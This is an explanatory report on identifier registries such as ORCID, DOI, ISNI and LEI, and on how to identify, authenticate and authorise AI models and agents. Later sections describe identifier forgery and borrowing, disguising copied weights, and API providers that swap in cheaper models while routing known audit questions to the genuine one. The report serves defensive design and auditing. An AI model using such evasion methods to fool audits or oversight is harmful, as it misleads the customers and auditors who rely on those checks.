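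A name that meets none of these conditions becomes a provisional record, which the public can't see. Usually the program has found either no match or too many. If it gives a pair of records a similarity score of 60 or more, it marks them as a possible match. A librarian can then view them side by side and choose "equal", "unequal" or "unknown". A merging program carries out the decisions twice a day. ISNI's manual, *Editing*, tells members not to merge records when they are unsure, and to refer such cases to a Quality Team at the British Library and the French national library. After a merger, the surviving record keeps the other record's number, so a search for that number still works.

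Many records contain too little information for anyone to decide quickly whether two of them describe the same person. Armitage and colleagues found a full ISNI record for the singer George Michael and a provisional one with almost nothing in it except the name. They looked up the code of the organisation that had supplied the provisional record, found that it was an association for identifying performers on recordings, and concluded that the two records were "likely" for the same person. For a less famous performer, the question may be impossible to settle.

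The Quality Team also checks numbers that the program has already assigned. It regularly reviews random samples, aiming to keep duplicates and mixed identities together below 5 per cent (MacEwan and Berbain, 2019, *Quality Team*). Sampling is a good method because it can find errors that nobody has reported. But 5 per cent is a target, not a measured rate, and it is generous, since a registry with 16.5 million ISNIs could meet it with more than 800,000 faulty records.

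According to guidance from the PCC, a cataloguing cooperative of libraries, ISNI does not count several provisional records for one identity as duplicates, because only members can see them. This is reasonable for public users, but it also means that ISNI can keep its duplicate rate down by leaving difficult names without a public number.

### How the LEI system checks for duplicates

Duplicates are easier to detect in the LEI system than in ISNI because most companies already have a number in a business register. Two records with the same number from the same register very probably describe the same company. Every LEI issuer must run a new record through GLEIF's duplicate check before publishing it. The check also covers applications pending at other issuers, in case a company has applied to two at once.

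GLEIF's *Check for Duplicates Dictionary* (2021) sets out how the software worked at that time:

1. It tidied the record, ignoring capital letters, extra spaces and an opening "the", and treating different spellings of a legal form, such as "S.A." and "Société anonyme", as the same.
2. It looked for the same LEI code on another record.
3. It compared registration numbers without their punctuation. AB-123.456.789 matched AB123456789 if both came from the same business register, but not if they came from different ones.
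4. It looked for names that were the same after tidying, so that "YES Bank Inc." matched "yes-bank, Inc".
5. It looked for names that were nearly the same.
6. It removed matches that were probably false, including companies with similar names in different countries.

For the fifth step, the software used three measures of similarity. The simplest, the Levenshtein distance, counts how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. "Flux Project" becomes "Flex Project" with one replacement in twelve characters, which gives a similarity of 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. In GLEIF's example, the software flags an existing Flex Project as a possible duplicate when Flux Project, LLC applies. It does not flag Flux Project GmbH, even though the main part of the name is identical, because GmbH is a different legal form.

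The software needed a separate rule for investment funds, because names such as Investment Fund 4 and Investment Fund 5 differ by one character but belong to separate funds. It applied this rule to numbered series if at least one of the records carried the label "fund". In another of GLEIF's examples, it correctly leaves out Investment Fund 4, which has the label, but flags Investment Fund 3, which lacks it. The names of successive AI model versions also often differ by one digit, so a registry without a similar rule would keep reporting new versions as duplicates of old ones.

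GLEIF has since changed the method. *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2026) explains that the software now also turns parts of each record into vector embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It uses these lists and the registration numbers to select possible duplicates, then scores each one on its name, address, legal form, country and date of creation. This should help with companies whose names differ but whose other details agree. People at the issuers still review the results.

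### Challenges from outside

Anyone can challenge a published LEI record, for example because the company already has another LEI. The challenger fills in an online form and supplies evidence, such as a link to a business register. GLEIF passes the challenge to the issuer responsible for the record, which investigates and consults the company if necessary. According to GLEIF's *Challenge LEI and vLEI Data*, issuers aim to finish within ten business days. A challenger who disagrees with the result has 28 days to resubmit the case with new evidence, as Manolova describes in a later post.

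Issuers closed 4,868 challenges in June 2026, after three days on average, and changed the data in 3,252 cases, or 67 per cent. The summary of GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report August 2026* (2026) puts the August share at around 80 per cent, but the report's table gives 2,750 changes from 3,990 closed challenges, which is 69 per cent. Either figure suggests that most challengers had information the issuer lacked.

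Very few of these changes concern duplicates. Issuers marked only 20 more LEIs as duplicates in June, so even if all 20 began with a challenge, they made up less than 1% of successful challenges. Outsiders can more easily notice a wrong address than a second record under another name.

To prevent abuse, GLEIF's challenge form includes a test that is meant to block automated challenges, and GLEIF reviews users' identity and intentions before letting them submit challenges in bulk. A registry of AI agents would need similar protection from the start, because a company could otherwise have its own agents file thousands of complaints against a competitor's agents.

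### What the duplicate rates measure

GLEIF puts the duplicate rate below 0.2 per cent. The table shows how the figures changed in 2026, starting with GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report December 2025* (2026).

| Month | LEI records | Marked as duplicates | Share | Newly marked that month | New LEIs that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,165,230 | 6,305 | 0.199% | 22 | 29,932 |
| June 2026 | 3,357,829 | 6,448 | 0.192% | 20 | 32,132 |
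| August 2026 | 3,416,672 | 6,483 | 0.190% | 17 | 26,468 |

The share includes only duplicates that somebody has found. Once an issuer has marked a record as a duplicate, it no longer misleads anyone who reads the label. The harmful duplicates still look like ordinary records, so they are missing from the share. The true rate must therefore be higher than the published one, but the figures don't show by how much.

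The 2021 rules suggest where some undetected duplicates might be. The software compared new applications only with companies listed as active. It discarded similar names from different countries, so it could miss a duplicate if one of the company's records gave the wrong country. It would also have missed a company that had changed its name and had no registration number on file. New duplicates also take time to find, which may partly explain why the share of duplicates is falling while the registry grows.

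The number of duplicates found can depend heavily on the method of detection. In August 2023 the library organisation OCLC began using a machine-learning model to look for duplicates in WorldCat, its catalogue of library holdings. ISSN International Centre's *Implementing AI to further scale and accelerate WorldCat de-duplication* (2025) reports that this led to the removal of 5.4 million records, which had been in the catalogue all along. The LEI system has far better data to match on, so a discovery on that scale is unlikely there, but a jump in its duplicate count after GLEIF's change of method would not mean that issuers had become careless.

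In an independent study, Baglioni and colleagues estimated that 0.1 per cent of ORCID records with at least one publication belonged to people who had registered more than once. They looked for publications claimed by two iDs whose holders had the same first name and surname. This method finds researchers who added the same article to both records, but it misses those who used one iD for early articles and another for later ones, or who created an iD for a single submission and never added anything to it, which is how Jisc and OpenAlex think many duplicates arise. The researchers call their figures lower bounds, and the true rate is probably much higher than 0.1 per cent.

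Their estimate for conflation is even less informative. They estimate that 0.00005 per cent of the records they examined combine several people's work. That would be about ten records even if all of ORCID's 21 million iDs in 2024 had publications, yet one member of staff at Northampton could describe two cases from a single university. The method looks for record holders who are very unlikely to have written everything on the record, such as a journal or an institute registered as a person. An iD that several real researchers share is much harder to spot.

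A related but more common error is attaching an iD to the wrong author. Baglioni and colleagues found that this had happened at least once to 0.5 per cent of the iDs. It often happens when someone types in the iDs of several co-authors and swaps two of them. ORCID's own record may be correct, but the article shows one researcher's work under another's iD. An agent's software could make the same mistake by sending a merchant an identifier copied from the wrong settings file.

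### Copies and descendants of open models

If anyone can download a model, a registry can easily find exact copies by storing the hash of each weights file and looking up the hash of every new one. Two people who upload the same weights to Hugging Face can still get two DOIs. These are duplicates if each DOI identifies the model version, but not if it identifies the repository.

An altered copy has a new hash, so it needs a different test. If two models have the same design, a checker can compare their corresponding weights one by one, for instance with the cosine measure that GLEIF has used for names. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that different laboratories trained separately will normally show almost no similarity. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model remains close to its parent. A merged model should resemble each parent somewhat.

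Someone who wants to hide a copied model can defeat a simple comparison of weights. The internal units of a neural network have no natural order, so an engineer can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. A checker then has to work out the new order before comparing the weights. A person can also train a new model on the answers of an old one. The new model may behave much like the old one without inheriting any of its weights, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is a copy.

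Outsiders can compare hosted models only by their answers. They can put the same questions to two services and look for agreement, preferably on questions that unrelated models tend to answer differently. Models from two laboratories that used much of the same training data may give similar answers even if neither laboratory copied the other, and a new set of standing instructions can make one model sound like two. A test based on answers is therefore more prone than one based on weights to conflate different models or count the same model twice.

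The LEI arithmetic applies here too. Suppose a registry holds a million models and its test for a common origin gives a false alarm once in a thousand comparisons. Every new model would appear to have about a thousand false relatives. If the registry first narrowed the search to models of the same design and size, and found five thousand, it could expect about five false relatives, which a person could examine. The narrower search would miss a descendant whose owner had added or removed layers, so the registry should also ask owners to declare a model's parent, and should use the test mainly to check those declarations.

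A registry should handle a match between two models differently from a match between two company records. If one company has two LEIs, that is a mistake, and one of them should be retired. A fine-tuned model and its parent need separate, linked identifiers, so merging their records would conflate two different models. The similarity score alone won't show which model came first, although the publication dates often will.

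### Agents that cost almost nothing to create

An operator can make a second agent by copying a folder, and a program could make a thousand in a few minutes. Some people conclude that no registry could enforce a rule of one identifier per agent, and that the rule should apply to operators instead. The registry would then make sure that the bicycle company has only one identifier, and worry less about how many its agents have.

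ORCID's experience with spam supports the first part of the argument. Baglioni and colleagues describe fake records created by people with no connection to research, who only want to advertise websites through links. ORCID marks these links so that search engines ignore them, which removes most of the benefit, yet people still create the records and ORCID's staff still have to delete them. An agent identifier could be worth much more to an abuser than such a link, since it might let a blocked agent back into a merchant's shop.

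Matching would not help much either, because similarity is weaker evidence of a duplicate for agents than for companies. Two companies with the same name, address and creation date are almost certainly one company, but two agents with identical instructions may belong to different repair shops that bought the same ready-made agent. A registry that merged them would hold each shop responsible for the other's orders. An operator who wants to disguise a duplicate can also have a language model reword its instructions in seconds. Strict matching would miss that duplicate, and matching loose enough to catch it would merge many unrelated agents.

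But this objection applies much more to deliberate duplicates than to accidental ones. If ORCID is any guide, many duplicates will come from people who have forgotten an earlier registration or want to get past a form. Software for building agents could easily create duplicates too, by requesting a new identifier at every installation. It could prevent most of them by first showing operators the identifiers they already have. A rule of one identifier per agent is worth having for honest operators, even if dishonest ones can evade it.

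Accidental conflation will also happen. When the bicycle company opens its second shop and copies the purchasing agent's folder, the copy may include the identifier. Two agents will then place orders under the same identifier, as the Northampton students published under one iD. A merchant who sees two sessions at once can't be sure anything is wrong, since one agent may run several sessions. The company knows it has made a copy, so the software should ask it at that point whether to register a new agent.

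Basing uniqueness on the operator also makes it easier to search for duplicates. Suppose each of the 3.1 million active entities in the LEI system ran ten agents. Searching for duplicates among all 31 million agents would mean comparing about 480 trillion pairs. Searching only within each operator's ten agents would mean comparing 45 pairs per operator, or about 140 million in total. This smaller search would still find the duplicates most worth finding, because agents that belong to different operators should have different identifiers anyway.

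Merchants could then apply their limits to the operator. If a parts merchant allows the bicycle company twenty cancelled orders a day in total, the company gains nothing by dividing them among forty agents. The merchant no longer needs to know whether the forty are really one agent. An investigator would still want to know, because a fault may affect only one agent, but could ask the company.

One operator can still appear as several. Under AICID, which ties AI scientists to people's ORCID iDs, someone with eleven iDs could appear to be eleven responsible people. A fraudster can also form several companies and legitimately obtain an LEI for each. The LEI system records links between companies and their parents, but in June 2026 only 138,950 LEIs, about 4 per cent of the total, had a recorded parent relationship. Many of the others have no parent company, and two firms with the same private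 owner may have no shared parent company to connect their records. Forming a company still takes more time and money than copying a folder, so a limit on identities per operator is much more likely to stop someone who wants a thousand identities than someone who needs only three.

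## Proving that an agent or model is the one named

Anyone can type an identifier into an order form, so a parts merchant who receives an order with a purchasing agent's identifier on it learns only which agent the sender claims to be. The identifier names an agent, authentication proves that the sender is that agent, and authorisation establishes that the agent may do what it is trying to do. At a bank counter, an account number names the account, a card and PIN authenticate the customer, and the overdraft limit determines whether the customer may withdraw £900.

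Checking who an agent is and checking what it is allowed to do are separate tests, and an agent can pass one and fail the other. A thief can buy things with a stolen payment card because the purchase goes through without proof of who is buying. An agent that has proved its identity may still have no authority to spend £1,600 on inner tubes.

Chan and colleagues point out that DOIs and ORCID iDs provide no reliable way to verify that a document or person is the one the identifier names. A forged copy of the DOI Handbook can carry the same DOI as the real one, 10.1000/182, and an author can put a stranger's iD on a manuscript. This does little harm in a footnote, because few people gain by forging one, but it does much more when the identifier can release a payment.

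### Tampering, forgery and borrowing

The usual defence is a digital signature. The signer's software creates two matching large numbers, called keys. It keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. The software can use the private key to compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

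Suppose the laboratory creates an identifier for this morning's instance of the purchasing agent and attaches the auditor's February certificate. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on such an identifier. In tampering, someone alters the identifier on its way from the repair shop to the merchant, perhaps by changing the date on the certificate. The encrypted connections that websites already use would expose the change. In forgery, an attacker invents an identifier and claims that the laboratory created it. If the laboratory signs its identifiers, a merchant who has the laboratory's public key can reject the fake. In borrowing, an attacker copies a genuine identifier and presents it for a different agent. The signature doesn't prevent this, because the laboratory did sign that identifier.

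Borrowing is the hardest of the three to stop. Chan and colleagues suggest adapting C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to photographs and other content, to tie each identifier to particular outputs of one instance. A merchant's software can also send the agent a random number to sign with a private key whose matching public key is part of the identifier. A thief who has copied only the identifier can't sign the number, and a recording of an earlier reply won't work because the number is new each time.

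Even then, the merchant knows only that the sender holds the key. If the bicycle company copies its agent's folder for the second shop, the private key may be copied too, and both agents will then pass every challenge. An owner can also lend an identifier deliberately. Chan and colleagues expect owners to be somewhat reluctant, since a borrower could ruin the identifier's reputation, but they do not settle how common lending would be.

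Weak authentication can be worse than none. If merchants accept identifiers without checking them, a scammer can place orders using the bicycle company's identifier, and the company will have to explain orders it never placed. A firm of fifteen people may not have the expertise to show where the system went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence. They also name a fourth condition, that the merchant trusts whoever created the identifier, but they set it aside, along with the separate problem of a genuine registrant who signs something untrue.

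### Signing in with an ORCID iD

ORCID offers a partial remedy. A journal that wants an author's iD can send the author to sign in on ORCID's website, so the journal never sees the author's password. If the author agrees, ORCID passes the iD directly to the journal's software without the author typing it. Chan and colleagues are right about the printed iD, but their verdict is too broad for ORCID as a service.

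Signing in proves that someone controls an account, but not that they are the researcher named on it. The married couple at Northampton who shared an iD could both have signed in. If a journal asks only the submitting author to sign in, someone still has to type the co-authors' iDs and can swap two of them.

A DOI has no account to sign in to, but a reader who doubts a PDF can follow its DOI to the publisher's copy and compare the two. A merchant can't check a purchasing agent this way, because the genuine agent isn't available to inspect.

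### Borrowed passwords and NIST's project

Many agents now authenticate as somebody else. *Back to the Future*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2026, describes people routinely sharing their passwords with agents. If the bicycle company's manager does this, the merchant's log will show that she ordered forty boxes of inner tubes, and nobody reading it later can tell whether she or her agent placed the order.

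The access keys that merchants issue to software are also weak proof of identity, because most work for whoever holds them, and owners often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. NIST recommends short-lived keys with narrow permissions, and points to methods that make the sender prove possession of a private key, so that a stolen access key is useless by itself. It also wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates it. Asking a person to approve every action is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

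NIST is planning a project to show how existing identity standards could be used to prove that an agent is the one named. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed it in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments until 2 April. They treat identification, authentication and authorisation as separate problems and ask, among other things, what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether its identity should last longer than one task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session listed for 10 November.

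The project has not got much further. NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. By mid-November, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) had released a summary of the comments received and was still taking feedback on a rolling basis, but it had not yet published a draft project description. The NCCoE project page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

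The first phase would be of limited use to a parts merchant in any case, because the merchant's problem is almost entirely with external agents. Booth and colleagues restrict that phase to agents inside an organisation, where one employer controls both the agents and the systems they use, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

### From the LEI to the verifiable LEI

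The LEI system has gone furthest towards a credential that strangers can check. An ordinary LEI is public, so a fraudster can copy the bicycle company's code into any agent's record. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) is an individual proposal, with no official standing, for an internet protocol. Under it, a merchant who finds a bare LEI in an agent's signed record can conclude that the record's issuer named that company as the owner and that the company exists, but not that the company agreed to be named.

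The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a signed credential that contains an LEI. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Glossary* (2026) describes a chain of these credentials that starts with GLEIF and ends with a person who represents a company. For the bicycle company and its manager, the chain would have three links.

| Who signs | Who receives the credential | What the signature vouches for |
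|---|---|---|
| GLEIF | A qualified vLEI issuer | GLEIF has evaluated the issuer, and does so again every year |
| The qualified issuer | The bicycle company | The company has an LEI in good standing, and the issuer has verified its representatives |
| The qualified issuer, at the company's request | The manager | She holds a stated official role in the company |

The identity checks include a live session, such as a video meeting, in which the representative must respond to a challenge message. The response links the person in the session to a key. For less formal roles, such as a buyer who deals with one supplier, the company can sign the last credential itself.

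A merchant's software checks the chain from the bottom. It confirms that the issuer signed the manager's credential and that GLEIF signed the issuer's, and it stops there because it already has GLEIF's public key. The whole chain depends on that key, so GLEIF requires several authorised people to sign together and has appointed outside organisations that can step in if too few of them are available.

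Credentials also have to stop working. If the manager leaves, another authorised representative asks the issuer to revoke her credential. The issuer may also have to revoke a credential without a request from the company. Before issuing a vLEI, it must look up the company's LEI and confirm that the company is active and the registration is current. If either later stops being true, the credential becomes "subject to revocation", but someone still has to revoke it, so a careful merchant would look up the LEI as well.

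Hood adds a rule for checks that fail or can't be completed. A broken signature or a revoked credential makes the result invalid, but if the merchant can't reach the servers that hold the revocation data, the result is indeterminate, and no policy may relabel it as valid. The merchant may still accept the order if it records that it did so. Without this rule, an attacker could disrupt the network to get a revoked credential accepted.

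### A mandate for one purchase

The vLEI chain ends with a person. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026) proposed adding one link, the Agent Mandate Credential, which an authorised person signs and gives to an agent. The mandate states what kinds of action the agent may take, up to what amount, with whom and until when. The agent has its own key, and its identifier is formally a branch of the authorising person's identifier, so anyone who checks the agent can trace it to that person.

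GLEIF's main example is a finance director whose agent moves foreign currency, but an agent ordering inner tubes would follow the same steps. Suppose a manager signs a mandate authorizing an agent to buy bicycle parts from four named merchants, for at most £500 an order, until 31 December.

1. The agent finds that stock is low and prepares an order for forty inner tubes at £4 each, or £160.
2. It sends a payment instruction to the company's payment provider, along with the credentials that lead from the company's LEI through the manager's role to the mandate.
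3. The provider verifies every signature, checks for revocations and compares the order with the mandate.
4. A separate program, which GLEIF calls a policy engine, checks conditions that may have changed since the manager signed, such as sanctions lists and how much the agent has spent that month.
5. The provider pays the merchant through its own access to the payment system. The agent never holds the company's banking password.
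6. The software adds a signed entry to an audit trail.

If the agent misreads the pack size and orders forty boxes of ten, the total is £1,600 and the provider refuses the payment at the third step. Every signature on the order is genuine, so authentication alone would not have stopped it. If the manager had set the limit at £2,000, the payment would have gone ahead, and the audit trail would make it hard for the company to deny authorising the agent.

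The design's weak point is the delay between revoking a mandate and everyone finding out. GLEIF estimates that a computer can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has recent copies of the keys and revocation data, but needs several seconds if it has to fetch everything afresh. GLEIF also roughly estimates that Americans make 28 million consumer purchases a day of the kinds that agents might handle. Verifying those purchases would take one server about eight hours at a millisecond each, but would occupy about 1,300 servers around the clock at four seconds each. Providers will therefore store copies. If a provider refreshes its copies once an hour, and the purchasing agent gets stuck in a loop and places an order every five seconds, the agent could place up to 720 orders after the manager has revoked its mandate. The monthly spending limit would probably stop it sooner,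 because the policy engine has to check that limit for every order.

Nobody can use Agent Mandate Credentials yet. GLEIF has not defined their exact format. Its paper describes them once as holding the limits and once as an identity credential linked to a second credential that holds the limits. Payment providers would need a standard way to receive and check the chain. GLEIF has also not decided whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent. The closest thing to a demonstration is Agent-Anchor, a hackathon entry that lets customers check during a call or chat whether an agent represents a company. Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, describes it as a prototype.

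GLEIF argues that controlling what agents may do could, for now, matter more than settling what each agent is. GLEIF has an interest in saying so, since mandates would create demand for LEIs, but the argument is persuasive for payments. The payment provider needs to know that the company authorised a £160 order, and has little reason to care whether today's agent is the same one as last year's. A merchant who has been sent hundreds of cancelled orders has more reason to care whether it is dealing with the same agent again.

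### Which weights produced the answer

When the laboratory updates its model in April, the manager's mandate stays valid and every signature still passes verification. GLEIF lists this as an open problem because nobody can yet confirm that the agent running at the time of a purchase has the configuration the company authorised.

If the laboratory signs each answer from its service, customers can confirm that the answer came from the laboratory. Because the key belongs to the laboratory and not to the weights, signatures on answers from the March model and the April model would be equally valid. Adding a version name to the signed answer would help honest customers of an honest laboratory and give them evidence if the name proved false, but they would still have to trust the laboratory to name the right version. Kech reports promising research on identifying models directly, but notes that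 none of it is in production and that it would not show who is accountable for an agent.

Some providers have a reason to mislead customers about which model they run. Many companies rent out models whose weights are public, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how such a company could charge for a large model, such as the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, while running the 70-billion version or a heavily compressed copy. If the bicycle company moved its agent to a cheap host like this, it would see the answers but not which model produced them.

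Auditors need a statistical test rather than a comparison of individual answers, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same model can answer the same question differently twice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with a genuine copy of the model that the auditor runs locally. Suppose the auditor puts a question once to the service and 99 times to the genuine copy, gives each answer a numerical score and sorts all 100 by score. If the service runs the same model, its answer has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in any given place. Over many questions, the service's answers should be spread evenly across the 100 places. If they bunch together, the service is probably running something else.

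Zhu and colleagues tried the test on compressed models, models with harmful fine-tuning, services with added instructions meant to defeat the model's safeguards, and entirely different models. With the same limited number of questions, the test detected changes more reliably than earlier methods. Its questions also look like ordinary traffic, which matters because a dishonest provider that recognises an audit can send the auditor's questions to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper substitute.

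A sensitive test may mistake an honest service for a fraudulent one, because two providers can run identical weights with different equipment and settings and produce slightly different patterns of answers. To address this, *API-TAIL* (2026) first estimates the service's effective temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and adjusts for it. It then counts the answers that remain very improbable under the genuine model and compares that count with those from a range of legitimate configurations.

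On services running two families of models, the audit kept false alarms within its chosen limit at all 26 of the plain, honestly run ones. It also detected providers that substituted another model for only 10 per cent of requests. Detecting them took a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of the auditor's computing time. A much smaller sample could miss the substitute. If a provider diverts one request in ten, an auditor who sends ten has a 35 per cent chance of never reaching it, while one who sends 300 will reach it about 30 times.

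Twenty-six services is a small sample. A test that exceeded its false-alarm limit at one honest service in nine would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of staying within it at all 26. Someone also has to choose which configurations are legitimate, because the test can't determine what the identifier refers to. If the auditor includes lightly compressed copies, the test will tend to pass a service that runs one, even though a registry might list that copy as a separate model version.

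Providers can also evade these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examines several evasions, including random substitution and special treatment for known test questions, and finds that tests based only on answers work against some but not others. Tests that use the probability the model assigns to each word are stronger, but a provider can withhold those probabilities.

The limits are more basic for the purchasing agent. An auditor needs a genuine copy to compare with, and nobody outside the laboratory has one for a model with secret weights. An outsider could save a large set of answers in February and look for a shift in April, which might show that something had changed but not what had replaced it. The result also describes a service over hundreds of requests, so it can't establish whether the genuine model or the substitute ordered the forty boxes. The merchant sees only orders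 and can't put test questions to the model, so the bicycle company or an auditor would have to run the test and vouch for the result.

Special hardware could provide direct proof. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't alter, then sign a statement of what they loaded. If the statement included a hash of the weights, a customer could compare it with the hash on the February certificate. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls this approach promising, but providers would have to adopt it, and dishonest providers have the least reason to do so.

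Another approach is to make the model's identity matter less. GLEIF describes a design by the security company Terminal 3 in which any model can plan a purchase without being trusted by the system. A separate program in sealed hardware holds the keys, enforces the spending rules and signs the payment. If the bicycle company used this design, an unannounced update to the model could still lead to a bad order, but the program would block any order outside the mandate.

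### Whose signature to trust

A registry may seem unnecessary if a merchant or its payment provider can check a signed mandate on the spot. Without one, nobody would have to maintain a central list of millions of short-lived agents, and no registry operator could learn from the lookups who trades with whom.

But a valid signature from an unknown key doesn't prove who signed. In a few minutes, a fraudster can create keys for a made-up foundation, issuer and bicycle company, and have each sign the next one's credential. Every signature will be valid, and only a merchant who already knows GLEIF's real public key can tell that the chain doesn't lead back to GLEIF. Browser makers solve the same problem for website certificates by building in a list of the organisations whose signatures the browser accepts. Such a list is a small registry. The vLEI also depends on a much larger one, since issuers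 have to look up a company's LEI before they sign, and anyone who checks a credential needs an up-to-date source of revocations.

Credentials reduce what a registry has to hold. A payment provider can approve the £160 order without finding the purchasing agent in a central database, as long as it can find the company and the people entitled to vouch for it. Merchants who want to share complaints also need a persistent agent identifier, because a complaint may outlast a mandate. If the manager signs a new mandate each month for a new key, a merchant who blocked the agent in January will not recognise it in February unless both mandates contain the same agent identifier.

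## Who should issue AI identifiers

A merchant can check a signature without help, but has to rely on someone else to decide whose signatures to accept. Browser makers decide this for websites and GLEIF decides it for vLEIs, but nobody does so yet for AI systems.

Issuing identifiers involves three jobs, which can be split between organisations: setting the rules and deciding who may issue, keeping the list of which identifiers exist and what they stand for, and dealing with applicants. Dealing with applicants means checking documents, answering emails and sometimes refusing people. The older registries divide these jobs in different ways, and the division matters most when an issuer closes, cheats or becomes too powerful.

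### How the older registries divide the work

| Identifier | Who sets the rules | Who assigns identifiers | Where the records are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCID iD | ORCID's board | ORCID | One registry |
| DOI | The DOI Foundation | 12 agencies and their registrants | A separate database at each agency, with a shared lookup |
| ISNI | The ISNI International Agency | A central system, at the request of many agencies | One central database |
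| LEI | A committee of regulators, and GLEIF | Competing issuers | At each issuer, with a combined public file at GLEIF |

ORCID does all three jobs. Researchers everywhere get their iDs from one website under one set of terms, and nobody can move an iD to another issuer. Universities, publishers and funders join as members and elect the board. Vidal and Monperrus credit this mixed board with making ORCID a trusted, neutral service. Neutrality matters because a researcher who disagrees with ORCID has no other issuer to turn to.

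The DOI Foundation supplies the DOI lookup service and leaves almost everything else to its agencies. It is the registration authority for ISO 26324, the international standard behind the DOI, and the agencies it appoints govern it in turn. According to Crossref, these agencies offer different services, so a journal that registers with another agency can't use Crossref's system for warning readers about a correction or its tools for linking references. The Japanese and Chinese agencies and two European ones avoid some of these limits by sharing their records through Crossref, which gives them access to its matching system.

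Crossref therefore advises governments that require DOIs to specify which agency's DOIs they mean. The advice is sound, though Crossref has the most to gain from it because it has roughly half of all DOIs and, by its own account, the vast majority of DOI use.

ISNI's agencies have much less freedom. These agencies, which include national libraries and, since 2018, YouTube, collect names from creators or from their own catalogues. The central system then matches each name to an existing number or assigns a new one, so YouTube can request an ISNI for a musician but can't create one.

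The LEI system separates rule-making from issuing the most. The regulators' committee oversees GLEIF and settles policy questions, such as what counts as a parent company. GLEIF accredits the issuers, checks for duplicates and publishes all the issuers' records together. The issuers compete for customers, and a company can move its LEI from one to another.

### Closures, concentration and a breakaway

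This design had a small test in spring 2026, when the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing LEIs. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) shows 2,217 LEIs transferred out of the exchange between April and June, and 2,216 transferred to Financijska agencija, a state-owned Croatian agency that GLEIF had just accredited. The companies kept their codes. The first four characters of an LEI show which issuer created it, but any accredited issuer can maintain the record afterwards.

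This was an orderly closure with a willing successor, and it involved very few LEIs. Bloomberg manages about 496,000, and its sudden failure would be a much harder test. Agents would also be harder to transfer to a new issuer than companies. A new issuer can take over an LEI by taking over its record, but an agent's credentials carry the old issuer's signature, so the new issuer would have to sign them again before merchants stopped accepting the old ones.

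Companies also change issuers by choice, though not often. In the same quarter, the German issuer EQS gained 3,734 LEIs from other issuers and lost 1,255. Excluding Zagreb's, the four largest outflows totaled about 4,500 of 3.1 million active LEIs. The right to switch may discourage issuers from treating companies badly even if few companies use it, but we can't tell from these figures whether it does.

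Competition between issuers does not prevent local near-monopolies. Bloomberg has the largest share of active LEIs worldwide, at about 16 per cent. GLEIF calculates a concentration figure for each country, which rises as a single issuer accounts for more of the country's LEIs. It was 14.9 per cent for Luxembourg, 81.8 per cent for the United States and 97.4 per cent for China.

Crossref reports that several fake DOI organisations have appeared in recent years, and the DOI Foundation warns about them at the top of its website. The foundation can expel an agency that breaks its rules, but it has no such power over outsiders who sell strings that look like DOIs. Buyers can at least check a string by entering it in the official DOI resolver. AI identifiers have no official resolver yet, so a fraudster could sell "certified agent IDs" to small firms, and the bicycle company would have nowhere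 to check them.

A registry can also lose its users without doing anything dishonest. In 2016 Crossref, DataCite and ORCID began looking for a way to identify the universities and institutes that authors list as their affiliations. ISNI had already assigned identifiers to hundreds of thousands of organisations, many of them through Ringgold, a company that sold its own database of institutions. But Crossref and its partners wanted records that anyone could download and reuse without a licence, a governing body from the research community, and a registry devoted to affiliations, which were a small part of ISNI's work.

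Research bodies, including the California Digital Library, launched the Research Organization Registry (ROR) in January 2019. Its first records came from GRID, a dataset that the company Digital Science had compiled and released for free reuse. Many universities now have both an ISNI and a ROR identifier, and ROR's records list the ISNI so that software can convert one to the other. ISNI's numbers worked well as identifiers, but the research bodies duplicated them because they wanted to control the records and use them freely. AI laboratories or merchants could do the same to a registry whose terms they disliked.

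### State filing systems

China already runs a filing system for generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 filed services on 31 October 2026. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so it rose by 497 in ten months, more than in the whole of 2025.

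A company that builds an application on another company's filed model has a lighter duty, which is to register with the local internet regulator. Companies had registered 955 applications by the end of October. Each application must then show the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. This lets users trace an application to the service beneath it, a link that agent registries elsewhere lack. But the number identifies a service, so it is more useful for identifying the provider than the exact weights. The filing also works much like a licence, which gives the issuer a power over AI companies that no DOI agency has over publishers.

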